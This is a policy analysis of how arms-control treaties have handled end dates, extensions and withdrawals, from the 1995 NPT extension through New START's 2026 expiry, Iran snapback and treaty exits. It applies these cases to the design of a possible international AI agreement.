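China exploded a nuclear device on 15 May, three days after the conference closed. When other governments complained, it replied that it was exercising utmost restraint by conducting only the minimum number of tests. In June France announced up to eight tests in the Pacific. According to the Acronym Institute, the American defense department had reportedly been allowed to argue for an exception permitting small test explosions, but only once the extension was secure.

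Public anger at the French tests pushed governments toward a test ban. By mid-September the United States, France and Britain had all accepted a complete ban with no exception for small explosions. The UN General Assembly adopted the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty in September 1996, within the deadline. But states had promised in 1995 only to finish negotiating the treaty. The US Senate rejected it in 1999, and it has never entered into force. More than thirty years after the conference, there is still no treaty banning the production of nuclear material for weapons, and no Middle Eastern zone free of weapons of mass destruction.

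The review process also disappointed its designers. The 1995 conference failed to agree on a final declaration about how the treaty was working, partly because senior diplomats had spent their time on the extension. Later conferences did no better overall.

| Review conference | Agreed final document? | Result or main dispute |
|---|---|---|
| 2000 | Yes | Thirteen practical steps on disarmament |
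| 2005 | No | The agenda and the status of earlier commitments |
| 2010 | Yes | Twenty-two actions on disarmament |
| 2015 | No | A proposed conference on a Middle Eastern zone |
| 2022 | No | References to the Ukrainian nuclear plant that Russia had occupied |
| 2026 | No | Language about Iran's nuclear program |

Kimball and Rydell (2020), in *The NPT in 1995*, see the steps of 2000 and the actions of 2010 as building on the 1995 commitments. The 2022 conference set up a working group on "further strengthening the review process" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *Chapter C Previous Conferences*, 2026). The parties evidently thought the 1995 reforms had not been enough.

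The 2026 talks ended on 22 May, when the president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, saw no consensus and decided not to put an eight-page draft to the conference. He called a third failure in a row "disastrous". The Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026) reports that the United States insisted on a sentence saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected the sentence and objected that the draft no longer condemned American and Israeli attacks on its inspected nuclear facilities.

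Observers disagree about how serious the problems are. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, stresses that a single regional issue caused the deadlock, as in 2015 and 2022, and argues that review conferences should not focus on such issues. Khotcholava (2026), in *The fault lines that persist six months on*, sees continuing divisions over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses of nuclear energy. Viet's account partly supports both views, since he named Iran as a very important reason for the deadlock but said other sections had also caused difficulties.

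The parties agreed on a final document at two of the five review conferences up to and including 1995, and at two of the six since. That difference is too small to mean much, so it would be a mistake to blame permanence for all of this. The 1995 conference did create a mismatch in the rules, however. A majority was enough to make the treaty permanent, but a review conference normally needs consensus to agree on anything, so any single government can block the accountability that was supposed to accompany permanence.

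### Did the non-nuclear states give up their leverage?

Nigeria predicted in 1995 that making the NPT permanent without a disarmament timetable would remove the urge to negotiate quickly. Events around the conference support this view, since the nuclear powers seem to have made more effort while they still needed votes. They made several concessions on testing and security in the four months before the decision. Within five weeks after it, one of them had tested a weapon and another had announced a series of tests.

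However, the old end date had achieved little for most of the treaty's first 25 years. Malaysia told the conference that the two largest nuclear powers had about 40,000 warheads between them, slightly more than in 1970. The major arms reduction treaties of the late 1980s and early 1990s owed more to the end of the Cold War than to the NPT's approaching deadline. An end date seems to provide the most leverage in the last year or two before it, so it provides little for most of a 25-year term.

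Letting the treaty expire would also have hurt the states that threatened to do so. The NPT's main benefit to most non-nuclear members is the assurance that their neighbors will not build bombs, so these governments could not easily persuade Washington or Moscow that they would vote to end it. This helps explain why so many governments that were unhappy with progress on disarmament still signed Canada's resolution.

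Rolling 25-year periods would have given them one more opportunity so far, in 2020, and by then they might have had the numbers to use it. In 2017, 122 states, almost all of them members of the NPT, voted to adopt a treaty banning nuclear weapons. That is more than half the NPT's membership, but many of those states might not have voted to end the main treaty against the spread of nuclear weapons. The threat of ending it might still have won some concessions from the nuclear powers, but it might also have led some states to prepare for the treaty's end.

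The pandemic delayed the 2020 review conference until August 2022. Under Indonesia's proposal, the treaty would have rolled over into a second period during the delay. If the parties had instead adopted a system requiring a positive vote to extend the treaty, it could have expired because nobody could hold the meeting, or governments would have had to improvise a legal solution.

The argument for permanence is that states plan differently when they do not expect a treaty to end. South Africa thought that any period under 25 years was too short to provide security. Canada and Australia argued that suppliers would be reluctant to share civilian nuclear technology under a treaty that might lapse. Most of the states still outside the treaty later joined, although opponents had warned that permanence would discourage them. Ten of these states sent observers in 1995, and eight of the ten, including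 Brazil and Cuba, became members. Israel and Pakistan did not, and neither did India, which had stayed away from the conference. India and Pakistan both tested nuclear weapons in 1998.

These accessions fit the view that permanence made the treaty more stable, but they do not prove it. Some of the eight were probably going to join anyway, and North Korea announced its withdrawal from the permanent treaty in 2003. At most, the record shows that permanence removed one occasion for a crisis. It did not keep every member in or bring in the states that most wanted nuclear weapons, and the disarmament promises carried less weight after the vote.

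### What a treaty's text can supply

Article X.2 of the 1968 treaty made the 1995 result possible by setting a date for a conference and letting a majority of the parties choose to make the treaty permanent. It did not let the conference end the treaty at once. An AI agreement could include the same terms. Whether its members could then make it permanent without a new vote in their legislatures is a separate legal question.

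The text could have avoided some of the trouble by specifying whether ballots were secret, how to choose among several proposals and what would happen if the parties reached no decision. The secret-ballot dispute helped the opponents in 1995 by making the majority less sure of itself, but an AI agreement should not depend on that kind of accident. A deadlock over procedure could be far more dangerous if some members believed that the limits on AI training had lapsed in the meantime.

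An AI agreement could also require the leading states to keep their promises before the other members vote on permanence. In 1995 the non-nuclear states gave up the NPT's end date immediately in return for commitments to be met later. Suppose the AI agreement has a ten-year first term, and the leading AI states promise other members access to safety research or a share of the economic benefits. If those promises fall due in year eight, the other members can judge the results before they vote. Dated obligations in the treaty would also be legally binding, unlike the principles of 1995. Leading states may refuse to accept them, but the other members would do better to learn this before signing than after the extension.

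The treaty's indefinite extension depended on political conditions that no clause could have created. Washington and Moscow campaigned for it together, while their opponents could not agree on an alternative. Most members already thought that losing the treaty would be worse than keeping an unfair one, and Dhanapala found wording that let the opponents stay silent. In an AI agreement, the United States and China might be on opposite sides when the first term ended. A majority of all the members could then make the agreement permanent on paper while one of the two prepared to leave. Requiring the majority to include the leading AI states would prevent this, but it would also let any one of them block permanence.

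## Case histories of agreements that reached their end date

The NPT's parties extended the treaty indefinitely 25 years after it took effect. The United States and Russia have twice let a nuclear arms treaty expire, in 2009 and 2026. Iran's 2015 nuclear deal with six powers had no single end date, because its restrictions were to end one after another over 25 years.

| Agreement | Planned length | Rule for prolonging it | Outcome |
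|---|---|---|---|
| START I | 15 years from December 1994 | Successive five-year periods, if all parties agree | Expired in December 2009 without an extension |
| New START | 10 years from February 2011 | An extension of at most five years, if both parties agree | Extended in 2021, expired in February 2026 |
| Iran nuclear deal | Separate dates from 2020 to 2041 | None | Broke down from 2018; UN sanctions returned in 2025 |

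### START I and the fourteen-month gap

The United States and the Soviet Union signed START I, the first Strategic Arms Reduction Treaty, in July 1991. The text published by the U.S. State Department required each side to reduce its arsenal to 1,600 long-range missiles and bombers and 6,000 warheads. Under Article XVII, the treaty lasted 15 years unless a later agreement replaced it. The parties had to meet at least a year before it ended to consider an extension, and they could extend it for five years at a time. *START I*, a summary by the Nuclear Threat Initiative, describes this as an option to extend for "unlimited five year periods", meaning that the parties could extend the treaty any number of times, but it would end unless they made a fresh decision each time.

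Washington and Moscow never used the option to extend the treaty. The former Russian diplomat Nikolai Sokov recounts that they let it expire on 5 December 2009 while still negotiating its replacement. They wanted lower limits and lighter inspections. The preamble of the new treaty describes its verification system as "adapted, simplified, and made less costly" compared with the old one.

The United States and Russia signed the replacement, New START, on 8 April 2010. According to the Congressional Research Service's *The New START Treaty* (2020), the US Senate approved it that December by 71 votes to 26, both houses of the Russian parliament followed in January, and it took effect on 5 February 2011. Negotiations took up four of the fourteen months without a START treaty, and ratification took the other ten. The Senate vote was fairly close, since approval required 65 of the 97 senators voting.

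On-site inspections stopped during the gap. Another warhead treaty, signed in Moscow in 2002, was still in force but offered little protection. The text reproduced by Outlook India set a limit of 1,700 to 2,200 warheads and an expiry date of 31 December 2012. The parties did not have to meet the limit until that day, and the treaty had no inspections of its own.

START I's fixed term caused the fourteen-month gap between it and its replacement. A permanent treaty would have kept inspectors at work until the new one was ready, and the two governments would probably have replaced it in 2011 anyway. The gap did little harm because both presidents wanted lower limits and had promised to keep working in the spirit of the old treaty. There is also little sign that either government prepared for a buildup, which it had little reason to do if it expected tighter limits the next year. The parties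 to an AI agreement could not count on such favorable conditions, and developers could train several generations of models in fourteen months.

### New START and the extension of 2021

New START allowed each side 700 deployed missiles and bombers, 1,550 deployed warheads and 800 launchers in all. Under Article XIV, the treaty "shall remain in force for 10 years" unless a later agreement replaces it (full text in NTI's copy, *Treaty Between the United States of America and the Russian Federation*). If either party raises the issue of extension, both must consider it, and any extension is "for a period of no more than five years".

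New START's extension clause is tighter than START I's, which required a meeting and let the parties extend repeatedly. The Russian news agency TASS describes the New START clause as allowing a single five-year extension, but the text also allowed a shorter one. Extending the limits beyond those five years by amendment would have required a new ratification, because under Article XV amendments enter into force by the same procedures as the treaty itself.

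The first Trump administration spent much of 2020 trying to bring China into the talks and had not agreed on an extension of New START when it left office. Joe Biden became president on 20 January 2021, sixteen days before the treaty was due to expire. Reif and Bugos (2021), in *U.S., Russia Extend New START for Five Years*, report that the two governments completed the extension on 3 February, with two days left. They did not have to renegotiate the terms, and the Senate did not vote.

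Biden's officials extended the treaty in two weeks, whereas ratification in 2010 had taken ten months, and no inspection right lapsed. This is the best evidence in these cases for putting an extension clause in the original text. But the extension also depended on luck, because if New START had taken effect three weeks earlier, its ten years would have run out while Trump was still in office. The drafters of an AI agreement could reduce that risk by requiring the parties to decide on an extension a year or more before the end date, instead of only requiring them to meet.

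### Suspension, then expiry

New START inspections stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic, and in August 2022 Russia barred inspectors from its sites. Russia announced on 21 February 2023 that it was suspending the treaty, according to the Arms Control Association's *New START at a Glance*. Article XIV lets a party withdraw on three months' notice but does not mention suspension, and the United States called the move legally invalid. Russia said it would still observe the numerical limits.

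The exchange of information collapsed soon afterwards. A senior Russian diplomat said that Moscow had stopped sharing information on its nuclear forces, including notices of missile tests (Isachenkov, 2023, *Russia stops sharing missile test info with US, opens drills*). Moscow then clarified that it would keep giving notice of launches under a separate 1988 agreement.

In September 2025, Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for one year after the treaty expired if the United States did the same. *The Aftermath*, by the Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, notes that the offer did not include verification. Trump told a reporter that it sounded like a good idea, but his government never formally replied. On 5 February 2026, the day the treaty expired, he wrote that experts should work on a "new, improved, and modernized Treaty" rather than extend New START.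 The treaty allowed no further extension, so the alternative to a new treaty was an informal promise to keep the limits.

### The limits since February 2026

Foreign Minister Sergey Lavrov told the Russian parliament on 11 February that Moscow would respect New START's central limits "only as long as the United States does not exceed" them (Liang, 2026, *New START Expires As U.S. Urges 'Modernized' Treaty*). The United States has made no such promise. Thomas DiNanno, the State Department's top arms control official, said it had nuclear capacity in reserve that it could deploy "if directed by the president".

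American and Russian officials reportedly discussed a six-month informal understanding in Abu Dhabi around the time the treaty expired. The Kremlin confirmed the discussion, but Christopher Yeaw, a US assistant secretary of state, said on 17 February, "I know of no such agreement", according to the Arms Control Association's *Nuclear Disarmament Monitor* (2026).

In July Gennady Gatilov, Russia's ambassador to the UN in Geneva, complained that Washington claimed to have a free hand. But he acknowledged that the Americans were not yet talking of increasing their warheads, only of being ready to (Mamrov, *Гатилов*, 2026). At the end of October, Balzer (2026) was still arguing in *A Note on Uploading Nuclear Warheads* that the administration would be right to "upload", meaning to put stored warheads back on missiles. This suggests that no large upload had begun, but outsiders can't easily check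 because the inspections and data exchanges that would have settled the matter have ended.

Diplomacy has produced very little. In September the Kremlin's spokesman, Dmitry Peskov, said that US-Russian arms control talks should have begun "yesterday" (DeCamp, 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’*). Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen on 19 November and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) calls this "woefully insufficient" and notes that there are still no bilateral or trilateral negotiations.

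The United States and Russia now both want more than New START contained. Washington wants any new deal to cover China's growing arsenal and Russia's shorter-range weapons, but China refuses to join disarmament talks at this stage. Lavrov said on 5 December that reviving the old agreements would hardly be useful and that Russia could not ignore the British and French arsenals, according to Kommersant's *Лавров усомнился в пользе возврата к прежним ядерным договорённостям с США* (2026). A new treaty has to deal with all these demands at the start, whereas simply extending New START would have postponed them.

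### Hedging before the end date

New START's main warhead limit covered only deployed weapons. Each side could store as many warheads as it liked, so both could prepare for the treaty's end without violating it. American officials had warned Italy in 1967 that states might do something similar if the NPT had a short term.

American preparations became visible about two years before the expiry. In 2024 General Anthony Cotton, then head of US Strategic Command, told senators that the country should seriously consider putting several warheads back on each land-based missile, according to TWZ's *USAF Ready To Make All B-52s Nuclear-Capable, Load ICBMs With Multiple Warheads*. That August, *Air Force says restoring nukes on some B-52s would cost $4.5 million* (Albon, 2024) reported the cost of making the bombers nuclear-capable again, which would reverse one of the treaty's main conversions. By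 January 2026 Congress had ordered the Air Force to return 30 of them to a nuclear role, according to Scappatura and Tanter (2026) in *After New START*. The Navy's reductions are also reversible. It had sealed four of the 24 missile tubes on its ballistic missile submarines to comply with the treaty, and its missiles often carried fewer warheads than they could hold, as TWZ explains.

The end date was only one reason for this planning. China was building up its forces and Russia had already suspended the treaty, and a permanent New START would have faced the same pressures. But because the treaty had an end date, the planners knew when they could lawfully use what they had prepared, and $4.5 million is so little by military standards that they could wait until late in the term to spend it. Two days before the treaty expired, Rose Gottemoeller, its chief American negotiator, warned the Senate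 that Russia might win a race to add warheads to deployed missiles.

### Would a permanent New START have survived?

Russia suspended New START three years before its end date, during the war in Ukraine. The treaty's fixed term did not cause the suspension, and a treaty of unlimited duration would probably have lost its inspections in the same way.

If New START had been permanent, Trump would have had to invoke its supreme-interests clause and wait three months to escape its limits in February 2026. Because it expired, he only had to leave a letter unanswered. He had called the Russian proposal a good idea, and neither government rushed to exceed the limits afterwards, so it is plausible that neither would have withdrawn that month. The treaty might then have survived as a legal limit, though without inspectors. It is harder to say whether it would have lasted much longer, because Washington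 had complained about what it left out.

An extension clause like the one in START I would have been a middle course. It would have let the two presidents prolong the limits again in 2026 without a new treaty, but both would have had to act, and Putin was offering to keep only the numerical limits. START I's parties could have renewed it but wanted a different treaty, and New START had no extensions left by the time one might have helped.

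### The Iran deal's staggered end dates

In the 2015 deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran agreed with the United States, Britain, France, Germany, Russia and China to limit its nuclear program in return for relief from sanctions. The deal was a political commitment, and the United States did not submit it to the Senate as a treaty. The UN Security Council endorsed it in Resolution 2231, which set further dates.

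| Date | What the texts allowed to end |
|---|---|
| October 2020 | UN restrictions on Iran's trade in major conventional arms |
| October 2023 | UN restrictions on Iran's ballistic missile program |
| October 2025 | Resolution 2231, including the power to restore sanctions |
| January 2026 | The cap of 5,060 centrifuges enriching uranium at the Natanz plant |
| January 2031 | The limits on the level of enrichment and the stock of enriched uranium |
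| January 2036 | Monitoring of key centrifuge parts |
| January 2041 | Monitoring of uranium ore concentrate |

Iran's pledge never to seek nuclear weapons was permanent, but the limits that kept it far from being able to build a weapon had end dates, and opponents of the deal concentrated on those. Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, told the US Congress in March 2015 that nearly all the restrictions would expire in about a decade. Senator Chuck Schumer, a Democrat, said that if Iran had not changed after ten years, the United States would be worse off with the deal than without it. Supporters replied that much of the monitoring would last longer, and that a future president would still have every option that was available in 2015.

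When Trump left the deal in May 2018, he called its "sunset provisions" totally unacceptable, though he also objected to Iran's missiles and its conduct in the region. None of the dates in the table had yet arrived, so the end dates had weakened support for the deal long before they could affect Iran's program. From 2019 Iran exceeded the limits step by step, but it was responding to the return of American sanctions, so this is poor evidence that it was hedging against the end dates.

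Permanent limits would have deprived opponents of a good argument, but Iran would almost certainly have refused them. The deal promised that Iran's program would eventually be treated like that of any other non-nuclear member of the NPT. The realistic alternative to staggered dates was probably later dates or no deal. Because the deal was a political commitment, a new president could easily leave it regardless of its end dates.

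### How snapback reversed the default

The Security Council normally needs nine of its fifteen votes to impose sanctions, and any of the five permanent members can veto them. If the Council had simply lifted its sanctions on Iran in 2016, Russia or China could have blocked their return. The drafters of Resolution 2231 avoided this by changing the question on which the Council would vote:

1. A participant in the deal notifies the Council of what it considers "significant non-performance" by another.
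2. The Council has 30 days to adopt a resolution that keeps the sanctions lifted.
3. If it adopts none, the earlier UN sanctions apply again.

Under the procedure for restoring UN sanctions on Iran, a veto could help bring the sanctions back but could not block them, so Britain or France could restore them alone. The United States tried to use the procedure in August 2020, but most Security Council members answered that it had given up the right by leaving the nuclear deal two years earlier. The resolution endorsing the deal named the United States as a participant but had no provision on whether it kept that status after leaving.

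Britain, France and Germany gave notice on 28 August 2025 that they were seeking to restore UN sanctions on Iran, after Israel and the United States had bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June. They offered to delay the sanctions for up to six months if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. On 19 September, only four Security Council members voted to keep the sanctions lifted, while nine voted against and two abstained. A Russian and Chinese proposal for a six-month delay failed by the same vote a week later, and the sanctions returned on the night of 27 September. Russia or China could have vetoed a proposal for new sanctions, but they could not veto the return of the old ones because the Council was voting on whether to keep them lifted.

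States responded differently to the snapback of UN sanctions on Iran. The European Union and Britain restored their own sanctions, while Iran, Russia and China called the snapback notice invalid and declared on 18 October that Resolution 2231 had expired on schedule. In November Iran ended an inspection arrangement it had made with the IAEA two months earlier. Because the sanctions would return unless the Council voted otherwise, a veto could not block them. But the Council still depends on member states to enforce sanctions, and two of the most powerful, Russia and China, did not accept that any were in force.

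The Europeans gave notice when they did in large part because the power to restore sanctions was due to expire on 18 October 2025. The procedure took 30 days, so they had to start it by mid-September or lose that power. They might otherwise have kept it in reserve while they negotiated. The enrichment limits it was meant to protect ran until 2031. An AI agreement could use the same mechanism, for example by restoring suspended export controls on advanced chips unless the members voted to keep them lifted. The power to restore them should last at least as long as the limits it enforces.

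## Case histories of withdrawal from permanent treaties

Nearly every arms control treaty of unlimited duration lets a single party leave. Since 2001 the United States has left three such treaties, North Korea has announced its exit from the NPT, and five European states have left the convention banning anti-personnel mines. Iran is now threatening to leave the NPT.

### How the supreme-interests clause works

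The clause comes from the Limited Test Ban Treaty of 1963, which banned nuclear tests everywhere except underground. According to *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (Bunn and Timerbaev, 2005), American negotiators wanted a right to leave partly because they needed the Senate's consent. Some senators might insist on being free to resume testing if China, which nobody expected to join, began to test above ground.

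The British and American draft listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a threatening test by a state outside the treaty. It also let a state that wanted to leave ask for a conference of the parties to assess the situation. Gromyko, for the Soviet Union, argued that any state could escape obligations that became contrary to its supreme interests, and he wanted no wording that hinted at China. The negotiators compromised on the phrase "extraordinary events" and dropped the conference.

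The NPT's version, Article X.1, has five elements:

1. The judge is the departing state, which may leave "if it decides" that the conditions hold.
2. The events must be extraordinary, must relate to the subject matter of the treaty, and must have jeopardized the state's supreme interests.
3. The notice must include a statement of those events.
4. The state must send the notice to all the other parties and to the UN Security Council.
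5. The notice period is three months.

The test ban treaty had required neither a statement of reasons nor notice to the Security Council. Brazil objected that the UN Charter gave the Council no part in withdrawals from treaties. Roshchin, the Soviet delegate, replied that the Council was responsible for international peace and could do its work better if it heard the reasons directly from the withdrawing state.

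Bunn and Timerbaev, who negotiated the NPT for opposite sides, conclude from this history that the Council and the other parties may judge whether a state's reasons are adequate. Egypt told the Geneva committee in 1966 that withdrawal should not be a matter of absolute discretion. But in 2005 the United States told the NPT review conference that withdrawal "remains a sovereign right".

The words "if it decides" support the American position on who makes the decision. Bunn and Timerbaev make a stronger argument when they say that the Security Council can respond to that decision. The UN Charter lets the Council act against any threat to the peace, whatever the departing state's reasons. The Council could therefore sanction a state that had excellent reasons for leaving, and a permanent member could veto sanctions even if the state's reasons were weak.

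Other permanent treaties have different notice periods and conditions.

| Treaty | Notice | Who receives it | Reasons required | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPT, 1968 | 3 months | All parties and the Security Council | Extraordinary events | None |
| Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, 1972 | 6 months | The other party | Extraordinary events | None |
| Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, 1987 | 6 months | The other party | Extraordinary events | None |
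| Open Skies Treaty, 1992 | 6 months | A depositary and all parties | None | A conference of the parties 30 to 60 days after the notice |
| Landmine convention, 1997 | 6 months | All parties, the depositary and the Security Council | A full explanation, on any ground | No exit until an armed conflict ends |
| Nuclear ban treaty, 2017 | 12 months | The depositary | Extraordinary events | No exit until an armed conflict ends |

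The nuclear ban treaty is the hardest of the six to leave. A state must claim extraordinary events, wait a year, and keep waiting if it is a party to an armed conflict when the year ends. Members of the NPT get the least warning of a withdrawal, although a state leaving it could do more harm than a state leaving most of the others.

### When one exit ends the treaty

The ABM Treaty restricted American and Soviet defenses against long-range missiles. Its supporters reasoned that if neither side could block a retaliatory strike, neither would dare to attack first or need to keep building more missiles. On 13 December 2001 President George W. Bush gave Russia six months' notice of withdrawal. In its statement of extraordinary events, the United States cited hostile states and terrorists that had acquired or were seeking weapons of mass destruction, but did not accuse Russia of any violation.

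Vladimir Putin called the US decision to leave the ABM Treaty a mistake but said it did not threaten Russia's security. The treaty ended on 13 June 2002, and the next day Russia announced that it no longer considered itself bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to remove multiple warheads from land-based missiles. The Russian parliament had approved START II only on condition that the ABM Treaty survived. Bunn and Timerbaev think the looser warhead treaty signed in Moscow in May 2002 was probably one of the concessions the United States made in return for leaving.

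The notice period gave Russia time to negotiate and the United States time to prepare. Two days after the ABM Treaty ended, workers in Alaska broke ground on silos for the interceptors the treaty had prohibited.

The INF Treaty, which banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometers, ended because the United States accused Russia of cheating. From 2014 the United States said that Russia had tested a prohibited cruise missile, later identified as the 9M729. Russia replied that the missile's range was under 500 kilometers. In February 2019 the United States gave six months' notice of withdrawal and immediately suspended its own obligations, citing Russia's breach. NATO supported the decision, and Russia suspended the treaty in return.

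The INF Treaty ended on 2 August 2019. Sixteen days later the United States tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometers. Russia promised not to deploy such missiles unless the United States deployed them in the same regions, then dropped the promise in August 2025.

A stricter exit clause would probably not have saved the INF Treaty. If Russia was violating it, as the United States claimed, the ban was already failing, and the law of treaties would have let the United States terminate it for material breach. The ABM Treaty is a better test of whether permanence holds a party to a treaty, because the United States itself said that Russia was complying. The United States still withdrew on six months' notice, and no court or other body ruled on whether its reasons met the treaty's standard for withdrawal.

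The ABM and INF treaties nevertheless lasted about thirty years each, twice as long as START I or New START. This comparison covers only four treaties, and the two START treaties regulated different weapons in different political conditions. But Washington and Moscow never had to agree on an extension to keep the ABM and INF treaties in force. A government that wanted to end either one had to announce its decision, justify it and wait for the notice period to pass.

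### When other members remain

Under the Open Skies Treaty, 34 states in Europe and North America let each other fly unarmed observation aircraft over their territory and shared the photographs. The United States gave notice of withdrawal on 22 May 2020, complaining that Russia restricted flights over its exclave of Kaliningrad and near its border with Georgia. Several European governments shared those complaints but regretted the decision and said they would stay. The conference that the treaty requires after such a notice met in July but did not change the outcome, and the United States left in November.

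Russia then asked the remaining members to guarantee that they would not pass their photographs to Washington and would allow Russian flights over American bases in Europe. It did not get the assurances it wanted and left on 18 December 2021.

The treaty stayed in force among the other 32 states, but without the two countries that had most wanted to watch each other. Russia left because American allies could still photograph Russian territory, while Russia could no longer photograph the United States. When one member leaves a treaty with many parties, the terms can become so much worse for another that it leaves too. An AI agreement among thirty states could legally survive the loss of the United States, but China might then see little reason to remain.

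More states withdrew from the landmine convention, but their departures undermined its purpose less. In March 2025 the defense ministers of Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland recommended leaving because the military threat from Russia and Belarus had grown. Finland also chose to leave. The three Baltic withdrawals took effect on 27 December 2025, Finland's on 10 January 2026 and Poland's on 20 February 2026. The UN Secretary-General and the International Committee of the Red Cross appealed to governments to keep the ban. Norway, which also borders Russia, stayed in the convention and said it regretted Finland's decision.

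The five departures did not set off a general exit, because most of the roughly 160 remaining parties have no border with Russia and no new reason to lay mines. The departures do show that neighbors facing the same threat can leave together, which makes it harder for the other parties to single out one of them for criticism.

Russia has never joined the landmine convention, so the convention's members could not respond to the Russian threat by enforcing the rules against Russia. The American case for leaving the ABM Treaty also concerned outsiders, as did the senators' worries about China in 1963. An AI agreement that left out a leading developer would give its members the same reason to withdraw, even if all of them were complying.

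The main test of the rule on armed conflict came in Ukraine. Ukraine joined the landmine convention in 2005 and has been at war with Russia, a heavy user of mines. Under the rule, a Ukrainian withdrawal could not take effect until the war ended. In July 2025 Ukraine instead notified the United Nations that it was suspending the convention, so the rule did not keep the ban working in the country where it mattered most. Several other parties objected that the text does not allow suspension. They had a strong legal case, since a state that could suspend the ban during a war would have no need to wait for the war to end.

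The rule against withdrawing during a war may also lead states to leave sooner. A government that fears an invasion must complete its withdrawal before the fighting begins, so it has to give notice at least six months ahead. The five states that left did so in peacetime. A similar rule against leaving an AI agreement during a crisis could lead nervous governments to leave at the first sign of one.

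### North Korea's disputed exit

North Korea joined the NPT in 1985 but did not accept inspections until 1992. Inspectors soon concluded that it had probably separated more plutonium than it had reported, and they asked to examine other places near its declared nuclear site. North Korea refused, and on 12 March 1993 it gave notice that it would leave the treaty. It said it was leaving because of Team Spirit, a joint American and South Korean military exercise, and because the inspectors were not impartial.

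Bunn and Timerbaev argue that neither reason met the standard in Article X.1. The exercise took place regularly and did not involve nuclear weapons, and the United States had removed its own nuclear weapons from South Korea in 1991. They also doubt that the alleged bias related to the treaty's subject matter. This second judgment seems too strict, since inspections are how the NPT's members verify compliance. But it is much harder to see how a request to inspect two more places could have jeopardized the country's supreme interests, unless the inspectors were likely to find evidence of a violation.

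China would not support an order to stay in the treaty, so the Security Council only called on North Korea to admit the inspectors. North Korea refused that too. Its threat to leave led to direct talks with the United States, after which it suspended its withdrawal on 11 June 1993, one day before it was due to take effect. Further negotiations led to the Agreed Framework of 1994, under which North Korea froze its plutonium program in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors.

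The framework collapsed after American officials accused North Korea in 2002 of secretly enriching uranium. On 10 January 2003 North Korea announced that it was leaving the NPT, effective the next day. It argued that it had already served all but one day of its three months' notice in 1993. It also complained that President Bush had placed it in an "axis of evil" and was planning a preemptive strike.

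One dispute over North Korea's exit is whether a state can suspend a withdrawal notice and resume it ten years later. Article 68 of the Vienna Convention lets a state revoke a notice before it takes effect, but has no provision for suspending one. If North Korea revoked its first notice, it needed a new one with a full three months, though that objection could only have delayed the exit until April 2003. Another dispute is whether its reasons were good enough. By relying on the old notice, North Korea also relied on the reasons in it, and an exercise held in 1993 could hardly justify an exit in 2003.

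The NPT's members have never settled whether North Korea has left the treaty. In 2005 the G8, a group of large industrial states, called on North Korea to return to "full compliance" with the treaty, which implied that it was still a member. Leaving the question open meant that other governments did not have to accept the withdrawal, but it did not restrain North Korea, which tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. An AI agreement could avoid the dispute over when a withdrawal takes effect with one sentence requiring a full new notice period if a state suspends its withdrawal and later resumes it.

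Analysts disagree about the consequences of North Korea's withdrawal from the NPT. Pilat (2020), in *A World Without the NPT Redux*, lists it among the challenges to the treaty as a withdrawal "without serious consequences". Julia Berghofer, in the European Leadership Network's *Protecting the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in turbulent times* (2026), writes that North Korea has shown that rejecting norms such as those against proliferation and testing has serious economic and reputational consequences. The two judgments are more compatible than they first appear. In 2003 the Security Council did nothing, because China and Russia insisted on negotiations. It imposed sanctions in 2006, five days after the nuclear test, and only then demanded that North Korea retract its withdrawal. The sanctions became severe, but they were a response more to the weapons than to the withdrawal, and they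 came after the withdrawal had served its purpose.

The NPT survived North Korea's departure, and no other state has left. South Korea and Japan did not follow, but both had American protection, which a treaty cannot provide by itself.

### Iran's threats to leave

Israel and the United States began attacking Iran again on 28 February 2026, after the bombing of June 2025. The attacks killed senior leaders, including the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, who had forbidden nuclear weapons by religious decree. A memorandum signed on 18 June was meant to end the war, but the fighting resumed within weeks. On 8 July a spokesman for the Iranian parliament's security committee said that another American attack could lead Iran to leave the NPT and change its nuclear doctrine, according to Xinhua's *Iran could pull out of NPT, change nuclear doctrine if U.S. attacks* (2026).

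Iran's leaders have kept their threat to leave the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) conditional. Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, said in September that they had not decided whether to withdraw and that the decision would depend on Washington's behavior (Xinhua, *Iran's decision on NPT withdrawal depends on U.S. behavior*, 2026). On 9 November the foreign ministry said that Iran remained committed to the treaty. Three days later the Assembly of Experts, the clerical body that appoints the supreme leader, called a review of membership an "unavoidable necessity" (Naharnet, *Clerics say Iran should consider withdrawal from nuclear treaty*, 2026). By 23 November parliament had registered several withdrawal bills and was waiting for the leadership to decide, the committee's chairman said (RIA Novosti, 2026).

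Members of parliament disagree about what leaving would achieve. Hossein Ali Haji Deligani submitted an urgent proposal in September, arguing that membership brought Iran nothing but harm. Another member, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, replied that Iran would follow the guidance of more senior officials and not leave. He thought that a state should withdraw only once it had a nuclear weapon, and that even debating withdrawal could do harm, according to the Egyptian news site Veto (2026). Izvestia (2026) reported that Russia and China do not support an Iranian exit.

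Ardestani's remark suggests that a state that announces its exit before it has a weapon gives its enemies three months' warning and a reason to attack. This risk may deter a vulnerable state from giving notice, but it also rewards one that builds the weapon secretly while still a member. A longer notice period would strengthen both effects, so it would need inspections good enough to detect secret work.

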